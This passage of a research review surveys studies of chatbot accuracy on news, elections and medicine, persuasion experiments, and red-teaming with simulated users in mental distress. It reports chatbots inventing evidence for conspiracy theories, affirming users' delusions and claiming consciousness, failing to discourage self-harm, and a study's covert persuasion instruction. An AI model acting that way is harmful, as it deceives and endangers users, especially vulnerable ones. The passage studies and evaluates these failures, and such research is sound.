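Chatbots also resist some leading questions well. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models with loaded questions about disputed claims in ten American states, such as that noncitizens vote or that drop boxes are insecure. In English, no model endorsed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini hedged in about a fifth of their answers.

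The difference probably exists because officials and journalists have repeatedly rebutted the familiar claims about voting, and a chatbot with web search can find those rebuttals. It can't find a published correction to a mistake that a user has just made up. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whose work features in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, similarly found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. If this explanation is right, a false premise matters most in questions about breaking news and obscure subjects.

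### Ordinary questions about the news

Even on questions without false premises, the 88% average in the study by Suzgun and colleagues overstates the chatbots' accuracy, because they chose from a list that always included the correct answer. When the researchers removed the options from a single day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. In the main test, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, GPT-5 got 85% and the older GPT-4o mini got 69%.

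More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot failed to find a relevant source or found one that gave different details. This was most common in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. The answer was marked wrong even though the chatbot had reported its source more or less accurately, so some of these errors reflect disagreements between sources rather than inventions. The researchers also sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have biased the searches towards English pages.

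The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used a much wider definition of failure. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that had come from audiences. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the chatbot had added to its sources.

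EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. Sourcing was the most common problem, significant in 31% of answers, while 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because 72% had poor sourcing. An answer with a missing or mistaken link is harder to check but may still be true, so the 20% figure is a better guide than the 45% to how often these chatbots misinformed people.

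Results also varied by question. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The trade war question calls for judgement, and graders might reasonably disagree about what a good answer should include.

Among the answers the BBC reviewed, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round, which it ran alone, to 37% in this one. Over an overlapping period, the rate of false claims that NewsGuard measured rose. Chatbots may have become better at ordinary news questions while web search made them more likely to repeat recent false claims.

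The broadcasters have a stake in these findings because chatbots compete with them for audiences, and the EBU used the findings to call for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work. The EBU was still quoting the 45% figure at a United Nations event in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), more than a year after the chatbots gave the answers behind it.

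### Questions about elections

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives a 90% chance that a chatbot's answer about the midterm elections will have at least one of three flaws: a factual error, a lean towards a party, or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. Forum AI is a startup co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta. In the test, released in May 2026, it put 3,136 prompts about politics and other subjects to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. AI judges graded the 12,542 answers, after Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

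The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports factual errors in nearly 36% of the election answers. The judges must therefore have faulted more than half of the election answers only for their slant or their sources. The 36% includes every answer with at least one error, and long answers contain many claims. If answers contain 20 factual claims each, and each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of the answers will contain an error.

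Those errors also vary in importance. Gemini put the 2026 rise in certain health insurance premiums in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Other answers gave a share price that was wrong by a few dollars.

Across all subjects, Forum AI found errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's, nearly the reverse of NewsGuard's scores nine months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in between. The tests also differed, since NewsGuard checked whether chatbots rejected planted falsehoods and Forum AI checked every detail of long answers. The AI judges disagreed with the experts about 14% of the time, more than ChatGPT's error rate. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. Forum AI was promoting its own grading technology, so it too benefits if people believe chatbots need outside graders.

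De la Fuente and colleagues also asked the chatbots 15 plain questions per state about matters such as registration, identification and postal voting, after consulting current and former election officials. These questions are a more useful test for voters than the loaded ones. Seven analysts graded the replies against full answers that the team had compiled from official sources.

In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete. Another 16% were essentially correct but omitted something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as November 4, a day late. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In Spanish, only 55% of all replies were accurate and complete.

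The models almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about voting, but they quite often gave inadequate answers about how to vote. The researchers chose states with recent legal changes or controversies, where errors were more likely, and asked each question only once. They also tested five of the six models through developers' interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. The grading is still relevant to voters, because someone who follows an incomplete answer could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

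### Medical questions

In February 2025, researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 prompts each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They classed an answer as problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), BMJ's announcement of the *BMJ Open* study, reports that 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic.

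Of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, rather than closed prompts, which often had one correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts and seldom expressed doubt.

The researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledged that this may have overstated how common bad answers are. The models were well over a year old by the time of the announcement. "Problematic" means that an answer could plausibly lead to harm. No patient acted on these answers, so in the OECD's terms they are closer to hazards than to incidents.

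### How often current models guess

Few of these audits cover the newest models. The firm Artificial Analysis tests new models as they appear, using questions on professional and academic subjects. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), measures what a model can recall without searching the web. The test deducts a point for each wrong answer, which weakens the incentive to guess described by Kalai and colleagues.

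Artificial Analysis (2025) defines a model's hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

In the firm's tests in October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not mean that it got 59% of all the questions wrong. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 60%, though only 12% of its replies are false. Another model gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. Its rate is only 10%, but it is much less useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard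 in September 2026, at 1%.

The rate can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model. The wide gap between Google's models and its rivals' is further evidence that developers can train models to guess less. But the test is a poor guide to how many false answers people should expect from a chatbot with web search.

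### Chatbots compared with search results

An error rate is hard to judge without knowing what people would have read otherwise. For an August 2026 comparison, NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to write a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran, or by actors aligned with them. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR entered them into four search engines. They did not use malicious prompts.

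The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed completely if it never challenged the claim, and a search engine did if the only relevant links on its first page of results repeated the claim uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search results. The AI summaries that some search engines place above their links failed more often than either, although Google's debunked most of the claims.

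The comparison is lenient to both search engines and chatbots. A page of results passes if it includes one relevant link that doesn't simply repeat the falsehood, even if the user clicks on another. A chatbot avoids complete failure if it adds a caveat, even a late one. Meta AI, for instance, wrongly told the researchers that a French magazine had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the responses counted as failures still gave useful context and links.

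Still, the result deserves some weight, particularly because NewsGuard has a commercial interest in finding the opposite. It suggests that someone who asks a chatbot about foreign propaganda in English may be better off than someone who reads through search results, even if the chatbot is wrong fairly often. This may not hold for questions about medicine or voting, where the first search result may be an official website.

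### From an error rate to harm

Only NewsGuard's analysts saw the chatbots' answers in its 2025 audit, and the audit doesn't show how many members of the public asked similar questions. The OECD's automated monitor of news reports still treated the audit as evidence of harm. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), describes chatbots "actively spreading false information and propaganda" and classes this as harm to communities.

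The number of people who ask a question can matter more than the error rate. If a chatbot gets 30% of questions about the latest propaganda wrong and 10,000 people ask one, 3,000 people receive a false answer. If it gets only 1% of questions about medicines wrong but a million people ask one, 10,000 people receive a false answer, and more of them may be physically harmed. About 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news in 2026, according to Reuters Institute figures cited by Advanced Television, but the audits don't weight their questions by how often people ask them.

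Most of these auditors also asked each question in a new conversation and graded a single reply. Real users ask follow-up questions, and their chatbots may remember earlier chats. A user who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot to check its sources, which could expose a mistake. A follow-up could also reinforce a mistake if the chatbot is sycophantic.

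## Experiments on people who receive chatbot advice or arguments

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to use different chatbots or no chatbot, then compare their decisions or opinions.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford recruited 1,298 adults online between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, aiming for a sample that resembled the UK population. Each person played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors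 listed the relevant conditions.

One group used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. Compared with these users, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and was also more likely to name the most serious ones.

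Choosing the best action probably matters more to a patient's health than naming the condition. The models alone chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People chose it about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot, so on this measure the chatbots did no detectable harm but didn't help either. Because the sample was meant to mirror the adult population, unusually vulnerable or uneducated users can't explain the result.

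### Where the conversations broke down

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below what the models achieved alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those, the user added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

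About half the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition then left it out of their final answer, which was an even larger loss. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that users listed, 38.7% were relevant, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Tests that replace users with a model may therefore miss failures that occur with real users.

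The participants were not ill or frightened, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that the improvement will necessarily carry over to users.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a larger experiment, offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and the people who had them more often felt prepared. But every group used a chatbot, and people can feel prepared while being wrong about their symptoms, so the trial doesn't show whether newer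 models would close the gap that Bean and colleagues found.

Chatbots could plausibly get more complete descriptions from users by asking guided questions. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that standard medical tests of LLMs skip the interview by giving the model a case that is already organized.

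### Whether users notice bad answers

Choosing between a chatbot's suggestions takes knowledge that most patients lack. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions phrased as a patient might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, but the laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably and much alike. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete. Ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 can't represent the public, but the result is consistent with the Oxford study.

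Links to sources seem likely to help only if people open them and read critically. People who trust AI search results more also spend less time evaluating them, so links may be least useful to the users who most need to check the results.

### Persuasion and accuracy

People using chatbots for medical advice were slow to take up correct suggestions, but people readily change their political opinions when a chatbot tries to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

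The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by about 9 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. The most effective of eight persuasive strategies was offering plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible.

The extra facts were less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the chatbot was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation,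 of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average condition had about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a chatbot which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". This suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product of making so many claims. In another of the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, and it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive, which supports that reading. Someone who asks a chatbot for the strongest possible case may therefore receive falsehoods that nobody intended.

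### Reducing belief in conspiracy theories

Chatbots can use the same methods to correct false beliefs. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reported on the first trials of this idea, which worked even for people who strongly distrusted AI. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the effect in two experiments with 2,193 Americans.

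Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model condensed this into a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After discussing the theory with a chatbot that argued against it, they immediately rated their confidence in the statement again.

In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the chatbot about something else, such as cats and dogs. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. That is a large effect for one conversation, although the average participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false.

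Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it works. In the first experiment, confidence fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a single tailored message with no conversation had an estimated 79% of the full effect. So the benefit seems to come mainly from relevant evidence, and a person with that evidence at hand might be able to provide it too.

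### Increasing belief in conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same method to test the opposite effect. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

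One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

The fourth experiment tested newer models and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Average change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
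|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which shows that developers can build chatbots that resist this kind of misuse. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini, though the share of its claims that were false was about half as large. This is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that making false claims adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

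When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. The debunking version worked about as well as before. The chatbot still raised belief largely by selecting true facts or stripping them of context, much like the "factual" sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' simulation of delusional spirals.

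Participants showed little sign of noticing the deception. When the standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, nearly a quarter of its claims were false, yet people rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking version's and saw it as no more biased. Later in the paper, Costello and colleagues report a pooled analysis in which the debunking chatbots got better ratings, but they don't reconcile the two results.

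These experiments measure what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to mislead. Most users' chatbots have no such instruction, but some may still encourage conspiracy theories. FitzGerald, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, and her colleagues posed as a "casually curious" user and questioned several chatbots about such theories. She reports that many did not shut the conversation down and some even encouraged the theories.

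### Who was easiest to persuade

Costello and colleagues searched their four experiments for traits that predicted how much people's views shifted. People who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions. Frequent AI users were more resistant, as were better-educated people to a smaller degree. Age and politics made no reliable difference. In a related study of voters, people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable, according to Scientific American.

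Unsophisticated users therefore seem somewhat easier to mislead. But Costello and colleagues estimate that even among the most resistant quarter of participants, belief would be about 17.5 points higher if the chatbot argued for a theory than if it argued against it. In the most persuadable quarter, the estimated difference was 39 points. None of these experiments recruited people in a mental health crisis, so they can't show how much more persuadable such people might be.

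### Warnings and corrections

Telling people in advance that a chatbot will try to change their minds seems to offer little protection. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.1 points among participants who were warned and 10.9 points among those who were not, a difference that could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues had too few participants to reliably detect the warning's effect unless it cut the drop in belief by more than half. A *PNAS Nexus* study cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

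Corrections worked much better. After people had talked to a standard GPT-4o that promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told them the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. The correction came immediately and addressed each false claim, because the researchers knew exactly what the chatbot had written. People misled outside an experiment would seldom get such a correction.

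### Why effects in daily life may differ

Most of these experiments recorded opinions within minutes of a single conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some of their participants a month later, more than half of the effect had gone, though the 36% to 42% that remained is durable by the standards of political persuasion. People can also change their survey answers without changing their behaviour, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

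A survey experiment also guarantees that the persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

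Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, this would correspond to a shift of about 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and about 21 for the open conversation.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in only 3.4% of conversations. Of the people assigned to covert persuasion, 40% never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt it. Velez and colleagues estimate that the brief mentions had an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the arguments because of the covert instruction. People whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. Even so, people in the covert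 group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased, and less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift the public's politics by changing a chatbot's instructions. But it covers only one issue, and a company could also train a model to be persuasive or give it biased sources.

The result applies much less to questions that users raise themselves. Somebody who asks about a severe headache gives the chatbot plenty of openings, and a person who returns every night to the same conspiracy theory gives it far more than Velez and colleagues' chatbot had. Researchers could not ethically leave a deceptive chatbot running in such conversations for weeks. An experiment with one short session could underestimate the effect on these users.

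Other experiments compare chatbots with the sources people might otherwise have used. Tappin's 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes experiments in which people who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing. They did about as well as people who searched the web. Comparisons with material written by experts gave mixed results, with chatbots sometimes doing worse. Most of this research used older versions of ChatGPT, and Tappin knew of no similar comparisons with more advanced models.

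## Red-teaming with simulated users in distress

Inducing a delusion in a real person would be unethical, so researchers invent a user with a particular illness or crisis, have a language model or a colleague play the part, and grade the chatbot's replies. This is a kind of red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. It measures how chatbots treat someone who seems unwell, but not what would happen to that person afterwards.

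### How a simulated conversation works

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used three language models per conversation. One played the user, another was the chatbot under test, and a third graded the replies.

Three psychiatrists wrote the 30 personas by combining each of five vulnerabilities with each of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, help with a risky plan or emotional closeness. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment (a fear of abandonment that leads people to seek constant reassurance). The model playing the user was told to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a failure, but it could not directly ask for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

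Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, with one user message and one reply per turn, but ended early if the chatbot failed. With nine chatbots and three repetitions, there were 810 conversations. The grader scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 measures of mental health risk, including an overall score for "concerning behavior".

The researchers were mainly looking for harm that builds up gradually. Their preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), gives the example of a manic user who describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep. The chatbot's enthusiastic response encourages the user to do more and sleep less. Similar encouragement might help a healthy person.

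Personas with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies and those with OCD the least. Simulated healthy adults with the same six aims received significantly less concerning replies. Chatbots may therefore give worse replies to vulnerable users, who are also easier to hurt. The replies became more concerning as conversations went on, but this may partly reflect the instruction to keep pushing for a failure.

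People can also play the user, as child-safety groups have done with accounts registered to invented teenagers. Human testers can improvise, but Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that manual testing is slow and hard to standardise, and that testers may fall back on the same few tactics.

### Replies to a single message

In simpler tests, researchers send a chatbot one message and grade its reply. In 2025 a team led by Jared Moore of Stanford tested chatbots as therapists and concluded that they could not safely replace human therapists, because the chatbots expressed stigma and responded inappropriately. The chatbots handled delusions worse than other conditions.

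Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested ChatGPT in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which *JAMA Psychiatry* published in March 2026. They wrote 79 messages that showed signs of psychosis, such as paranoia or grandiosity, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. In August 2025 they sent each message to three versions of ChatGPT, using a new chat each time. Clinicians who didn't know which version had replied rated each response as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

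For the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 26 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones. Some reports give 43, which comes from analysing the free version separately instead of together with the other two. Both numbers are odds ratios, which can make a difference sound larger than it is. If clinicians faulted 5% of replies to ordinary messages, an odds ratio of 26 would mean they faulted 58% of replies to psychotic ones, about 12 times as often.

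The paid version of GPT-5 did better than the free version, with an odds ratio of about 9. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users paid for it (Dolan, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, 2026). People at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor, so some of the most vulnerable users may have had the least safe version. Jutla added that testing single messages may understate the problem, since many reported cases involved very long conversations.

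### The same model in a fresh chat and a long one

A chatbot bases each reply on the text that fits in its context window, the limit on how much it can take into account at once. The original ChatGPT had room for about 3,000 words, so the start of a conversation soon dropped out. Some current models have room for hundreds of thousands. Models also adapt to patterns in this text, so a long conversation about a delusion makes the next reply more likely to resemble the earlier ones.

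In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.0 Instant while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, the chatbot took the name "Anima", claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for his belief.

The researchers then tested five other models with 16 messages. They sent each message alone, after the first 50 turns of this conversation or after all of it, presenting the earlier turns as the model's own chat. In one message, Lee suggests cutting himself off from his family. Human raters, who did not know which model had written which reply, scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

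| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk already 1.65 in a fresh chat; no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, then levelled off |

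When Lee asked about consciousness in a fresh chat, GPT-4o denied having any and attributed its replies to algorithms. With the full chat history, it called itself "an emergent mind". But even in a fresh chat, when Lee described a malevolent being in his mirror, GPT-4o suggested that he contact a paranormal investigator.

Gemini's failures were subtler. In a new chat, it warned Lee that sensing hidden patterns is often a sign of an approaching crisis. After 50 turns, it still urged him to take his medication, but argued that this would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. Nicholls and colleagues point out that such advice leaves the delusion intact, so a user who decides the chatbot has misunderstood the simulation no longer has a reason to follow it.

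Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer with more conversation history. In a fresh chat, they sometimes treated Lee's messages as philosophy or metaphor. With the earlier conversation included, they usually treated his beliefs as signs of illness, apologised for having played along and urged him to seek help from other people. Mehta and colleagues had recommended testing whether models can recover in this way after a bad reply. Claude still lapsed occasionally. In one reply after the full history, it told Lee that his log was real, while discouraging him from recruiting followers.

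The study used a single invented conversation and almost always collected only one reply from each model to each test message. Lee's beliefs also became more extreme as the conversation grew, so the results can't separate the effects of the conversation's length and content.

### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They selected 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, that contained the behaviours they wanted to study. They gave each model an excerpt up to one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.1 grade the reply for 16 behaviours. They then moved on to the user's next real message, regardless of what the model had said.

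Adding the 350 messages that came before an excerpt made replies worse. Among replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Length seems to matter in itself, because in another analysis 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the original chatbot had behaved that way.

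GPT-5.4 produced more delusional replies when it had a longer history, whereas the earlier GPT-5.2 became safer with a longer history in the study by Nicholls and colleagues. The difference may be because Lee's conversation escalates so clearly that a well-trained model can recognise it as a crisis. Real conversations are messier and often longer, so the real histories deserve more weight in predicting what a chatbot will do after weeks of use, even though they come from only 18 people.

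### Distress combined with a delusion

A chatbot might fail a deluded user because it doesn't detect their distress, or because it detects the distress but doesn't act on it. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues tested these two explanations in *Lost in Delusion* (2026). They created 30 personas from features of 40 reported cases and ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each with six models. Each persona had two matched versions. In both, the user became more distressed and eventually disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm someone. In one version, the user also held a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was sentient.

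GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. The other four were open models, which anyone can download and build into an app. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B confirmed the delusion in 41% of replies, and three smaller models did so in 53% to 61%. In the final, most serious phase, OLMo-3-7B, one of the smaller models, suggested outside help in 37.2% of replies to users who were only distressed, but in 8.3% of replies to users who also had a delusion.

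The models could usually detect the distress. When the researchers had them assess it before replying, they labelled it as moderate in at least 88% of messages from deluded users in the final phase. The main problem was that several models did not act on it.

Accepting the user's premises seems to do more damage than flattery. Aquilina and colleagues found that chatbots were less likely to suggest help after accepting a deluded user's premises for several turns in a row. In conversations without a delusion, they suggested help slightly more often after doing this. Nicholls and colleagues found that praise did not consistently accompany risky behaviour and that some of the most damaging replies contained none. A sycophancy test that checked only for praise would miss these replies.

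### Differences between generations

In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, newer models were rated less concerning than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Grok 4 did worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02 on the ten-point scale, compared with 3.02 for GPT-5 in second place. Claude models had also played the users and graded the replies, so the researchers retested Claude with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still lower than GPT-5's original score.

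Moore and colleagues found that OpenAI's models got worse and then improved. On the replayed conversations, GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32% of the time, GPT-4o 50% and GPT-5.4 16%. Grok 4.20 gave them about 70% of the time. The rate in the original chats was 86%, but comparing newer models with that figure would exaggerate the progress since then, because the researchers had deliberately selected harmful conversations. GPT-4o's 50% is a fairer baseline, because GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies for which the model is known.

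The first version of GPT-5 may have been only a modest improvement over GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two on single messages, and GPT-5.0 was the model that played Anima. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations and found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o and was better at referring users to outside help, but remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

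The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those may well be safer, but Grok's record shows that a newer model isn't always an improvement.

### Developers' tests and safeguards

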